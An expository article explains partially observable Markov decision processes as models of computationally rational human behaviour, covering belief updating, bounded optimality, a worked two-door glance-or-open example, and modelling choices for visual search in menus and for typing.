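# Partially observable Markov decision processes as models of computationally rational behaviour

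## Modelling a limited agent as a decision process with hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. Roboticists adopted the idea from operations research to plan the movements of machines with unreliable sensors. Cognitive scientists and researchers in human-computer interaction now also use it to explain human behaviour. They start from the hypothesis of computational rationality, which is that people pursue their goals as well as their surroundings and the limits of their minds and bodies allow. The modeller specifies the task, the goals and those limits, computes the best possible behaviour within them, and compares the result with what people do.

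One example is searching a page of image results for a picture of a castle with clouds, sky, a tree and water. Only the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, provides fine detail, and it covers about 2.5 degrees of visual angle. Tseng and Howes (2015), in *The adaptation of visual search to utility, ecology and design*, gave this task to 16 people in a laboratory. The thumbnails were 2.15 degrees wide, so people could see only about one picture clearly at a time. Each page held 36 thumbnails. One had all five features, one had four, two had three, six had two, and the other 26 had only one.

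Participants could click on any picture. Their score was the picture's value divided by the time they had spent looking. Under one payoff scheme, a five-feature picture was worth 200 points and a four-feature picture only 60, while under the other, each missing feature lowered a picture's value by 30 points. The first, steeper scheme made people examine more thumbnails, look at each for longer and choose better pictures. Packing the thumbnails closer together led to fewer but longer gazes.

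A model of this search has to predict where the eyes go next, how long they stay there, when the person stops looking and which picture they click. It also has to predict how these change with the payoff or the spacing, preferably without being rewritten for every new page. A fixed scanning rule is not enough. Howes, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interaction as an emergent property of a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* that people neither work through such a page from top left to bottom right nor search it at random.

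### From visible states to hidden ones

POMDPs extend a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities and expected rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The effects of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always knows which state it is in.

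That last assumption is plainly false of the person looking for a castle. A POMDP drops it. The world still moves from state to state as an MDP does, but the agent receives only observations, which carry partial or noisy evidence about the state. Written out, a POMDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, O, T, Z, R, \gamma \rangle$, and Howes and colleagues sketch how the image search would fill in its parts:

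| Part | Meaning | In the image search |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States | The 36 pictures with their features, and the point where the eyes rest |
| $A$ | Actions | Moving the eyes to a picture, or selecting one |
| $O$ | Observations | Reliable detail from the fixated picture, less reliable detail from around it |
| $T(s,a,s')$ | Probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ | The eyes usually land on the intended picture and now and then on its neighbour |
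| $Z(s',a,o)$ | Observation function: probability of observation $o$ once action $a$ has led to $s'$ | How fast reliability falls with distance from the point of fixation |
| $R(s,a)$ | Reward | More for a picture with more matching features, minus a cost for the time each eye movement and fixation takes |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much later rewards count |

Tseng and Howes gave a reward equal to value divided by time, whereas the sketch subtracts a penalty for time from value. The sketch's reward is easier to add up step by step, but it can favour a different search.

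The agent's aim is to maximise its expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite. It also has a more homely reading, which Kaelbling and colleagues give: the discounted sum equals the expected reward of an agent whose run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step.

What should the agent do with its observations? Reacting only to the latest one works badly. Kaelbling and colleagues' running example is a robot in an office building, and a robot of this kind would do the same thing in every stretch of corridor that looked alike. It needs some memory of what it has done and seen. One option is to keep the whole history of actions and observations. The other is to compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the hidden states, and to revise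 it after every step by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum on the right is the probability of each state after the action, given the old belief but not the new observation. Multiplying by $Z$ weights each state by how probable the observation is in that state. The denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

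Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third. The agent cannot tell the other three squares apart, and at first it gives each of them a probability of one third. It tries to move east. The move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. Before the agent looks, the four squares have probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It then observes that it is not at the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it tries to go east again and still does not reach the goal, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the far right, although it has never seen anything that marks that square, because each time it did not see the goal, it learned something about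 where it was.

In the image search, the belief update is simpler in one respect, because looking at a picture does not change the picture. The transition function therefore only moves the eyes, and the new belief about each picture's features is the earlier belief weighted by the evidence from the latest glance.

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that bears on the present state, so the agent can throw the history away. This has a useful consequence. The POMDP turns into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and the agent does know its own belief. A policy is then a rule $\pi$ that maps each belief to an action. Psychologists would call it a strategy. The best policy picks, for every belief, the action that attains the maximum in

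$$V(b) = \max_{a}\left[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b'_{a,o})\right],$$

where $V(b)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from belief $b$ onwards and $b'_{a,o}$ is the belief that follows action $a$ and observation $o$.

The second term makes looking worthwhile. A glance at another thumbnail scores no points and takes time, so the first term penalises it. But the glance sharpens the agent's beliefs, which helps it choose better. Mathematically, $V$ is convex, so the value after looking, averaged over what the glance might reveal and ignoring the time penalty, is never lower than the value of acting on the vaguer belief. The modeller therefore does not need to add a separate drive for curiosity or exploration. The agent values looking and clicking on the same scale, and it stops searching when the expected benefit of another look no longer outweighs the time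 penalty.

The first term appears to reward an agent for merely believing that things are going well. Kaelbling and colleagues reply that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the belief matches how often each state really occurs. This is reasonable for a robot with a good map, but for a person it is a substantial psychological assumption. It requires the searcher to have a fair idea of how rare five-feature pictures are and how far to trust peripheral vision. Tseng and Howes excluded each participant's first 20 test trials because they wanted to study people who had already adapted to the task. The assumption is much safer for such people than for first-time visitors.

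### Placing the person's limits inside the problem

A POMDP becomes a psychological model through the choice of what counts as the environment. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) divides the environment in two. The external environment is the task world, including the screen, the device and the physical setting. The internal environment is the person's own perception, attention, memory and body. On this account, people try to maximise subjective expected utility, and both environments limit how well they can do it.

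The policy is a controller that has access to the world only through the internal environment. In one cycle of the image search, the controller might issue a command to fixate a thumbnail. The motor system carries it out, taking some time and occasionally missing. The eye returns good detail from the new location and poor detail from its surroundings. Memory merges this with what it already held, perhaps losing some of it, and the controller picks its next command based on what memory now contains. The features of unvisited pictures are hidden because the eye is limited. If the modeller gives the agent a memory that loses information, the features of pictures it has already visited can become hidden too.

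A standard reinforcement learning (RL) agent has no such layer. RL is a family of algorithms that find a high-reward policy by trial and error, and in its usual engineering applications the agent connects directly to the external environment. Such an agent would receive all 36 pictures on the results page at full resolution, and after enough training it could pick the five-feature picture in a single action. It would do the task better than any person, but it would not help explain eye movements because it would not need to make any. Chandramouli and colleagues describe the agent in a computationally rational model as only "yoked" to the external world through its cognition. They often use RL algorithms too, but to compute the policy rather than to model how people learn, which other RL models address.

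The internal environment may be a few equations for visual acuity or a neural network trained to behave like some part of perception. Its memory can hold something simpler than a full probability distribution. In a model of menu search that Howes and colleagues describe, the belief is a list of relevance estimates, one set for each menu item, and the entries stay blank until the eyes supply them. Actions can be physical or mental, such as rehearsing a word or trying to recall one. The usual construction includes no penalty for the controller's own computation, an omission that a later section discusses.

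This division of labour is the main attraction of the approach. To predict behaviour under a new payoff or a tighter layout, a modeller changes the external environment and computes the policy again. With cognitive architectures, an older way of simulating the mind, someone usually has to write new rules by hand for each situation. The drawback of computing the policy is that the predictions depend on an accurate description of the agent's limits. If the modeller gives the agent the wrong kind of memory, the computed policy will still be optimal, but for an agent with limits that people do not have. Chandramouli and colleagues treat such misspecification as a central danger of the method.

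### Where the two ideas came from

The psychological half goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Economists had long modelled people and firms as perfectly rational, but Simon objected that real ones have limited time and ability to deliberate. His best-known alternative was satisficing, in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset aspiration level. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian agreed that satisficing described many real agents but argued that it gave no general account of how a limited agent ought to be built.

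Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality after ruling out three alternatives. An agent that always takes the best action cannot exist in any interesting environment, since choosing takes time. An agent that eventually computes the best action is possible but useless. A chess program could find the right move this way, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long. An agent that reasons about which computations are worth doing must also spend time on that reasoning. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimised over programs instead of actions or computations. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs the program that does best in its environment, out of all the programs its hardware could run.

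Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, carried this definition into psychology. They wrote the problem as

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim (\langle M,P\rangle,E)}\big[U(h)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the bounded machine (for a psychologist, a theory of the mind's fixed architecture) and $\mathcal{P}_M$ is the set of programs it can run. $E$ is an environment drawn from those to which the agent has adapted, $h$ is the resulting history of observations and actions, and $U$ gives the utility of that history. They chose a new name because "bounded rationality" had come to suggest a rejection of optimality altogether. They also insisted that it is the theorist who finds the best program. The person need not have optimised anything, because evolution, culture, practice or instruction could have produced the same program.

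Their equation is not written as a POMDP, but it translates easily into one. The machine becomes the internal environment, the program becomes the policy, and the utility becomes a reward summed over steps. The translation is narrower than the original because Lewis and colleagues have the machine limit which programs can run at all, whereas a typical POMDP model limits what reaches the controller and lets the controller compute any policy.

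Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, use the same name with a different emphasis. They examine how machines and brains weigh the value of a better decision against the computation needed to reach it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources, and "resource rationality" is now a near-synonym for "computational rationality". The version described in this section, with an internal environment and a computed policy, became established in research on human-computer interaction. Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes (2022), in *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, made it a general account of how people use technology. Its core assumption is that users do what is best for them given their cognitive limits and experience.

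The POMDP has a separate origin, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to a 1965 paper by the control theorist Karl Johan Åström. Operations researchers developed the model over the following decades. Kaelbling and colleagues brought their techniques into artificial intelligence and added a new exact solution algorithm. They emphasised a feature that matters a great deal for psychology: a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since nearly every action does some of both.

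An early model by Butko and Movellan, summarised by Howes and colleagues, treated the search for a target in a grid as a POMDP in which each fixation gave reliable information about one cell and weaker information about the cells around it. The learned policy was fast and accurate, and it generated human-like behaviour without a rule against returning to places already inspected, which earlier accounts had to add by hand. Sometimes it looked slightly to one side of the most probable location, where peripheral vision could cover several candidates at once. People seem to do something similar. Tseng and Howes cite a 2005 study by Najemnik and Geisler in which a model that moved its eyes to gain the most information about the target's location predicted human fixations better than one that moved them to the likeliest spot.

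The other model concerns monkeys that watch a cloud of dots, some drifting together to the left or right and the rest moving at random, and earn a reward for reporting the common direction. Rao (2010) cast this as a POMDP in which the animal can keep watching or commit to an answer, and showed that the reward-maximising policy could account for the animals' decision times. In the standard account, the drift diffusion model, the animal decides once the accumulated evidence reaches a boundary. Huang and Rao (2013) note in *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain* that fitting all the data with this model requires assuming, without independent justification, that the boundary moves closer over time. The POMDP does not need this assumption, because it treats the animal as uncertain about the strength of the motion as well as its direction. This is a gain in explanation, though it depends on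 the animals having roughly the right expectations about how hard the trials are.

### The order of the work

To build such a model, the modeller first specifies the external environment, the internal environment, the reward and how the agent represents what it has observed. It helps to decide in advance which features of behaviour the model should reproduce, because otherwise the modeller may be tempted to pick them afterwards to match the results.

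The next step is to solve the model by finding a policy that earns the most reward, or close to the most, under that specification. This step uses no human data. Lewis and colleagues stress this because a policy chosen to match behaviour cannot also explain why people behave that way.

To fit the model, the modeller uses each person's behaviour to estimate quantities that differ between people, such as eyesight, memory and what they care about. Chandramouli and colleagues urge modellers to keep these quantities separate from the policy's parameters, even when software adjusts both at once. Tseng and Howes show why the separation is useful. Their model of image search was simpler than a POMDP, with a strategy made of two thresholds: how many matching features a picture needs before the person clicks on it, and how many gazes to allow before settling for the best picture so far. They first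 fitted both thresholds to each participant, along with the noise in that person's vision. Then they kept the noise estimate, discarded the fitted thresholds and computed the ones that would have earned the most points.

The fitted and optimal values for the first threshold nearly coincide. Under the linear payoff, the fitted averages were 2.94 and 3.00 features at the two spacings, against a computed optimum of 2.94. Under the steep payoff, the fitted average was 3.81 and the optimum 3.94. The limit on gazes agrees less well. With widely spaced pictures and the linear payoff, the fitted value was about 35 and the optimum about 46. But the predicted score hardly changes once the limit passes 24 gazes under the linear payoff or 36 under the steep one, so participants had little reason to get it exactly right. Because the noise estimates came from the same trials, the comparison is a good test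 of the strategy but only a weak test of the assumed eyesight.

The modeller then checks whether the fitted model behaves like people in ways that the fit did not guarantee, and whether the method can estimate the model's parameters reliably. Finally, the modeller compares the model with rivals, including versions with some of the limits removed. By the standard Lewis and colleagues set, the data give no evidence for the proposed limits if an agent without them predicts the data just as well.

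Chandramouli and colleagues describe the workflow as tangled in practice, since modellers return to the specification when a check fails. They advise starting with a small set of phenomena and adding to it in each round. They also acknowledge that luck plays a part, because the random seed can affect whether the policy converges.

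## A two-option model solved by hand

The image search has far too many states to solve by hand, but a much smaller problem with the same parts takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A prize worth 10 points is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent can open a door, which ends the game, or glance first, as many times as it likes. Each glance deducts 0.5 points and indicates the correct door with probability 0.8. Errors on different glances are independent.

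| Part | In the two-door game |
|---|---|
| $S$ | Prize on the left, prize on the right, game over |
| $A$ | Glance, open the left door, open the right door |
| $O$ | "Left" or "right" |
| $T$ | A glance leaves the prize where it is; opening a door ends the game |
| $Z$ | A glance gives the prize's true side with probability 0.8 and the other side with probability 0.2 |
| $R$ | −0.5 for a glance, 10 for opening the correct door, 0 for opening the wrong one |
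| $\gamma$ | 1 |

The game needs no discounting, because every extra glance already lowers the total.

### How the belief moves

With only two places for the prize, a single number describes the belief: the probability $b$ that the prize is on the left. It starts at 0.5. After a glance that gives "left", Bayes' rule turns it into

$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

The first "left" takes the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and another takes it to 0.64/0.68, or 0.941. If the next glance gives "right" instead, the belief falls back to 0.5. The agent is then back where it started, but with one point fewer.

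Each "left" multiplies the odds on the left door by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "right" divides them by 4. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the two counts, so the agent needs to remember only which door is ahead and by how much. For example, six "left" glances and four "right" glances leave the same belief as two "left" glances.

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, study the same lead-counting rule as a way to combine the votes of workers who label an item. If the accuracy of a vote is known, seven votes to two is as convincing as six to one, because the lead is five in both cases. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis recall that users of the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk used to object that the two results are not the same. The objection is reasonable when the accuracy is unknown, because extra disagreement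 then suggests that the votes are unreliable. The monkeys in Huang and Rao's model do not know how accurate their evidence is, and their best policy accepts weaker evidence as time passes.

### Why the agent should wait for a fixed lead

The agent cannot recover the points it has already lost to glances. Each new glance deducts the same number of points, and the agent can take as many as it likes. The future therefore depends only on the current lead, not on how many glances the agent has taken.

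It remains to show that the agent should stop at large leads and not at small ones. Opening the left door at belief $b$ earns $10b$ on average, so the best achievable value $V(b)$ is never below $10b$. Suppose that opening is the best action at some belief $b_0$ above 0.5, so that $V(b_0) = 10b_0$. At certainty, $V(1) = 10$. Because $V$ is convex, it cannot rise above the straight line between these two points, which is $10b$. $V(b)$ therefore equals $10b$ from $b_0$ to 1, so opening is also best at every stronger belief. The same argument holds for the right door. The best policy is to glance until one door is $k$ glances ahead and then open it, for some whole number $k$. If $k$ is 0, the agent guesses without looking.

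The lead cannot be very long either, because even perfect information would add only $10(1-b)$ to the value of opening now. At a lead of three the belief is 0.985, so the agent could gain at most about 0.15 more points, which is less than the penalty for a glance.

Statisticians worked out the general theory in the 1940s. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, studied a test that collects observations until the odds between two hypotheses reach a preset bound. They proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis show that waiting for a fixed lead is the same test when the accuracy is known. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, added a penalty for each observation and another for choosing wrongly, and solved the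 case of two actions explicitly.

An agent that always takes three glances and goes with the majority is correct 89.6% of the time. An agent that waits for a lead of two is correct 94.1% of the time and takes slightly fewer glances on average, 2.94, because it stops after two glances if they agree and keeps looking if they conflict.

### Finding the best lead

To choose $k$, the agent needs to know how often each lead makes it correct and how many glances it takes. Write $p$ for the accuracy of a glance and $q$ for $1-p$. Take any run of glances that ends with the correct door $k$ ahead, and reverse every observation in it. The reversed run ends with the wrong door $k$ ahead. The original run contains $k$ more correct glances than wrong ones, so it is $(p/q)^k$ times as probable as its reversal. Since this ratio is the same for every run, it also gives the overall odds of ending at the correct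 door, and the probability of being correct is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+(q/p)^k}.$$

The probability that the agent is correct equals its belief in the chosen door when it stops. The agent that stops at a belief of 0.941 is correct 94.1% of the time, as expected if its model of the game is true.

For the number of glances, note that each one moves the lead towards the correct door by $p-q$ on average. At the end, the lead is $k$ in favour of the correct door with probability $P$ and $k$ against it otherwise, which averages $k(2P-1)$. Dividing the total movement by the movement per glance gives the expected number of glances,

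$$N = \frac{k(2P-1)}{p-q}.$$

Both formulas are standard results about a gambler who bets one coin at a time until he has won or lost a set amount. They are easy to check for a lead of two. Two glances agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and if they disagree the agent starts again, so it needs 2/0.68 = 2.94 glances on average.

The value of a lead is $10P - 0.5N$:

| Lead $k$ | Probability correct | Average glances | Value |
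|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.94 | **7.94** |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.85 | 7.42 |

The agent should wait for a lead of two. Going from one to two raises its chance of winning by 14 percentage points, worth 1.41 points, while the extra glances subtract 0.97 points. Going on to three adds only 4 percentage points, and the extra glances subtract almost another 0.97 points.

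An agent that looked only one step ahead would get this wrong. Suppose it is at a lead of one, where opening earns 8 on average, and it considers one more glance before opening whichever door then looks better. With probability 0.68 the glance agrees and opening earns 9.41. With probability 0.32 it disagrees, and opening earns 5. The average is exactly 8, so the glance appears to be a waste of half a point. But an agent that meets a disagreement does not have to guess. It can start looking again, and that position is worth 7.94. Counting this option, the value of another glance is

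$$0.68 \times 9.41 + 0.32 \times 7.94 - 0.5 = 8.44,$$

which beats 8. At a lead of two, the same calculation gives 9.02 for another glance and 9.41 for opening, so the agent stops. The value of looking depends on what the agent will do after it has looked, which is why a modeller has to solve the whole problem and not one step of it.

### Worse eyesight and dearer glances

If a glance is correct with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8, with everything else unchanged, the best lead drops from two to one. It also drops to one if the probability stays at 0.8 and the penalty for a glance doubles to 1 point.

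| Lead $k$ | Accuracy 0.8, price 0.5 | Accuracy 0.65, price 0.5 | Accuracy 0.8, price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | **6.0** | **7.0** |
| 2 | **7.94** | 5.92 | 6.47 |
| 3 | 7.42 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The agent with worse eyesight looks once, opens the door it saw and is wrong 35% of the time. It could be correct 78% of the time by waiting for a lead of two, but its glances now contradict one another so often that this takes 3.67 glances on average. The extra accuracy adds 1.25 points and the extra glances subtract 1.33, so looking once is slightly better, though an observer might call it careless. A later section covers how little an agent loses by using a slightly wrong strategy.

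In both cases, the modeller changed one number, in either the observation function or the reward function, and the computed policy changed without a new rule.

Substituting the two formulas into the value gives a compact account of why the changes act alike. With $c$ for the price of a glance,

$$V_k = 5 + (2P-1)\left(5 - \frac{kc}{p-q}\right).$$

The first term, 5, is the value of a blind guess. Lowering the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.65 halves $p-q$, which doubles the fraction, and so does doubling the price $c$. In both altered games, looking until the lead reaches three is therefore worth exactly 5, the same as a blind guess.

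In Huang and Rao's model of the monkeys, the best policy depends only on the ratio of the stakes of the decision to the penalty for an observation, and a larger ratio produces slower and more accurate decisions. The same holds for the doors, where halving the prize has exactly the same effect on the strategy as doubling the penalty for a glance.

Accuracy has a less regular effect. At a price of 0.5, an agent with an accuracy below 0.55 should guess without looking. Between 0.55 and about 0.66, it should look once. Between 0.66 and about 0.93, it should keep looking until one option has a lead of two. Above 0.93, it should again look only once, because one glance is nearly always enough. An agent may therefore look only once because its accuracy is low, because its accuracy is very high, or because the price of a glance is high. A later section discusses how to tell these causes apart in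 data.

Poor senses do not always lead to quick decisions. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a harsher game in which one of two doors hides a tiger. The agent loses 100 points for opening that door, gains 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. After each opening, the tiger moves to a random door. The best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When the reliability of listening falls to 0.65, the required lead rises to five. An agent that opened a door after a lead of only two would be 78% sure of its choice and would still lose about 15 points on average. Because a wrong choice is penalised so heavily, the agent has to keep listening until it is more confident, even when each observation adds little, whereas the agent looking for a prize loses much less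 by being wrong.

### What people do with the same choice

People respond in roughly this way when looking takes more time or effort. In a credit card fraud task that Howes and colleagues describe, participants decided whether to block a transaction using up to nine cues of varying reliability. In one version the cues were visible as text, and in another participants had to click on each cue and wait 1.5 seconds to see it. The optimal policy was to look at about six cues when they were visible and about four when they were covered, and participants also used fewer cues when they were covered.

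People look less optimal in tasks closer to the door problem. Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988), in *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making*, asked volunteers to act as doctors and decide which of two diseases a patient had. Each test was correct with probability 0.65, and a wrong diagnosis cost 25 cents. When each test cost a quarter of a cent, the best policy was to wait until one disease led by four results, which matches the formula above. But earlier studies of such tasks found that people demand a smaller lead as they buy more tests, and late in a sequence they often stopped with no lead at all. Forgetting the count does not explain this, because people with physical counters in front of them did the same.

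Busemeyer and Rapoport compared seven rules with their own data and found a shortsighted one the most promising. Under this rule, a person stops testing once the expected loss from deciding now is no greater than the total cost of the tests so far plus one more. In the two-door game, this person would open a door after three glances that split two to one, because the expected loss is 2 points and four glances would cost 2 points in total. The optimal agent would look again, because it ignores the cost of glances already taken.

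The best lead does shrink if each test costs more than the one before. Busemeyer and Rapoport calculate that in one such condition it falls from two after the second test to zero after the fifth. A defender of optimality could therefore argue that people find waiting more tiresome as a sequence goes on. But without independent evidence that they do, this explanation only redescribes the data.

People also adjust less than they should. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2025), in *Learning to hesitate*, found that participants gathered too much information when they should have gathered little, and too little when they should have gathered a lot. They attribute this to random errors in judgement. In some conditions, participants moved towards the optimal strategy with practice. The computed policy is therefore more likely to predict the direction in which people change than the exact number of times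 they look.

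## Describing the task, its statistics and the reward

The two-door game came with rules, but for most tasks outside the laboratory the modeller has to choose them, and the computed policy depends on every choice. Chen, Bailly and colleagues (2015), in *The Emergence of Interactive Behaviour*, modelled the task of searching a drop-down menu for a command. They specified the task in full, from the lengths of the words to the value of a correct click, and then computed how a person should search.

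### Deciding what the model is for

Chandramouli and colleagues advise modellers to decide on a model's purpose, its scope, the existing models it has to match or beat, and the measures of success before they build it. Modellers can refer to the purpose to settle later disagreements. A model meant to explain the mind needs parts that a psychologist can interpret, whereas one meant to run inside a design tool may give up some interpretability for speed or accuracy.

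Choosing which effects a model should cover takes more work. In *Model of Visual Search and Selection Time in Linear Menus*, Bailly, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2014) aimed to cover effects that were large, replicated in earlier studies, common in real menus and within designers' influence. Six effects met these criteria. People take longer when the menu is longer or unorganised, and when the target is further down or missing. They get faster with practice, and they either move the mouse along behind their eyes or move it only after their eyes have found the target. Bailly and colleagues left out the effects of colour, size and spacing.

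Chen and colleagues defined the task more narrowly. Their simulated person knows menus in general but is looking for a command in a menu they have never opened. The model therefore does not cover practice with a particular menu, which Bailly, Duarte and colleagues later modelled as a changing mixture of reading in order, recalling the command's position and looking at random.

Competing models of menu search were simulations written in cognitive architectures. One of them randomly applied either a rule that moved the eyes to the next item or a rule that moved them to a random unread item. Chen and colleagues wanted to predict the same behaviour without writing such rules, and they chose to compare search times and the proportion of gazes that landed on the target with human data.

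Chandramouli and colleagues advise starting small and building the model up in three or four versions, which they call a "research ladder". At each step, the modeller chooses a phenomenon and decides how closely the model should reproduce it, whether as a trend or in absolute numbers. For their typing model, they started with finger speed, then added errors and corrections, and finally eye movements. A ladder for menus could start with the slowing effect of longer menus, then add the advantage of organised ones, the pattern of gazes, and finally search times in milliseconds. When a step fails, the modeller has only a few new parts to check. A modeller with a complicated model that works can also go down the ladder, simplifying the model until the source of a problem becomes clear.

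### The task world and its statistics

The external environment is a simulation that the agent interacts with, and it has to run fast enough for millions of practice attempts. A menu is easy to simulate because it is a list of words, but deciding which lists the agent should see is harder. Someone who opens an unfamiliar menu has expectations from all the menus they have used before, so the best way to search depends on that whole population of menus.

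Lewis and colleagues therefore separate the ecological environment, which the agent has adapted to, from the evaluation environment, where the researcher observes it. They cite Anderson and Schooler's argument that forgetting is optimal because the chance of needing a piece of information falls as time passes. In a memory test where every item is equally likely to come up, the same forgetting looks like a defect.

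For the ecological environment, Chen and colleagues took the distributions of menu length, item length, group size and first letters from a survey of 60 Mac applications, which together had 1,049 menus and 7,802 items, or between seven and eight items per menu. Items had 11.5 characters on average, but the most common length was four. Item length matters because people can judge it in peripheral vision, so a very long command is easier to pick out than a four-letter one, which is similar in length to many others.

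The survey did not measure how closely the items were related in meaning, so 31 people each rated 64 pairs of commands from the Safari browser for how likely the two were to appear near each other in a menu. Chen and colleagues used the ratings both to construct artificial menus and to determine what the simulated person learns from reading a word. If the target is "Zoom" and the person reads "Minimize", the relevance is 0.75. Because the same ratings serve both purposes, the simulated person's sense of relatedness matches the menus perfectly, whereas real people often find commands grouped in ways they did not expect.

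The distribution of relevance can change the best strategy even if the person's eyesight stays the same. Howes and colleagues explain that if closely related items are rare, the agent should select one as soon as it sees it. If they are common, each is less likely to be the target, so the agent should look further before it clicks.

### What the state must contain

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. To check this, a modeller can ask whether two situations with the same description could have different prospects after the same action. In the two-door game, the location of the prize is enough while the game lasts. If each glance carried a larger penalty than the one before, the state would also have to include the number of glances so far, because that number would determine the next penalty.

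Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. After the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird saw the worm only when they were on the same square. It could plan very far ahead, but it treated its latest observation as the complete state, so it had no record of which corridors it had already checked.

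When rewarded only for eating, this bird found fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random found about 1,200. The planner probably did so poorly because it kept returning to the place where it had last eaten, the one place the new worm could not be. Another bird, which learned a POMDP and kept track of the corridors it had checked, found about 23,000.

Each added feature multiplies the number of situations that the policy has to cover, so modellers merge states. Chandramouli and colleagues report two conditions that make this safe. One is that every action gives the same reward in both states, with the same probabilities for what happens next. The other is that every action has the same expected total reward in both states, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards. Some forms of merging also work when these quantities are only nearly equal, and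 there is then a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. In the two-door game, six glances to four and two glances to none satisfy the second condition, so the agent needs to track only the lead.

Two states can call for the same action and still need to be kept separate. With the original reward values, the agent should glance again both when the evidence for the two doors is equal and when one door is a single glance ahead. If it stored both situations as "keep looking" and remembered nothing else, then after another "left" it could not tell whether the left door was one glance ahead or two, so it would not know when to stop.

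Chen and colleagues merge many states by discarding the words themselves and recording only how each item compares with the target. As a result, one policy can search for any command in any menu. In alphabetical menus, however, the merging loses the direction of the target, because the model records only how far an item's first letter is from the target's, on a scale of four levels. If the person reads a word beginning with M, the model records the same value whether the target begins with F or with T, although a person would look up for F and down for T.

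### Drawing the line between agent and environment

Chandramouli and colleagues ask whether a typist's finger belongs to the internal environment or the external one. A modeller could draw the boundary at sensation rather than at the skin, so that what the typist feels is internal and the finger's actual position is external. The modeller could also base the boundary on where the reward comes from. Chandramouli and colleagues advise against any strict rule and say the choice should depend on the application and on testing.

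The label alone does not change the mathematics, because under either label the finger's position is part of the state and the inaccuracy of its movement is part of the transition function. The results change when the modeller also changes what the controller can command and what it can observe.

In *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a controller that chooses the next key and a separate finger module that makes the movement and sometimes lands on a neighbouring key. The controller may not notice the error, because the finger hides part of the keyboard. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) have the controller send signals to 26 muscles of a simulated arm, so it has to learn even how to reach. Because the typing model does not have to learn to move an arm,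 it can describe when someone stops to proofread. The arm model can show details of movement, such as how a person might awkwardly press a button with the back of the hand.

Asking what should stay the same when the task changes helps the modeller separate the person from the task. If the modeller replaces the keyboard, the width of the keys may change, but the unsteadiness of the finger should not. A model that combined the two in one error rate per key would need a new estimate for every keyboard.

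### Choosing the reward

In most models of this kind, the main penalty is for time. Chen and colleagues give their agent 10,000 points for a correct selection, and subtract 10,000 for a wrong one and one point per millisecond. A correct selection is therefore worth 20 seconds more than a wrong one. Reading one more item takes about 440 milliseconds, including the eye movement, so the agent should read another item before choosing if that raises its chance of being right by more than about 2.2 percentage points. As this low threshold would suggest, the computed policy was correct 99% of the time. If the points for right and wrong selections were a tenth as large, the threshold would be 22 percentage points, and the agent would guess far more often.

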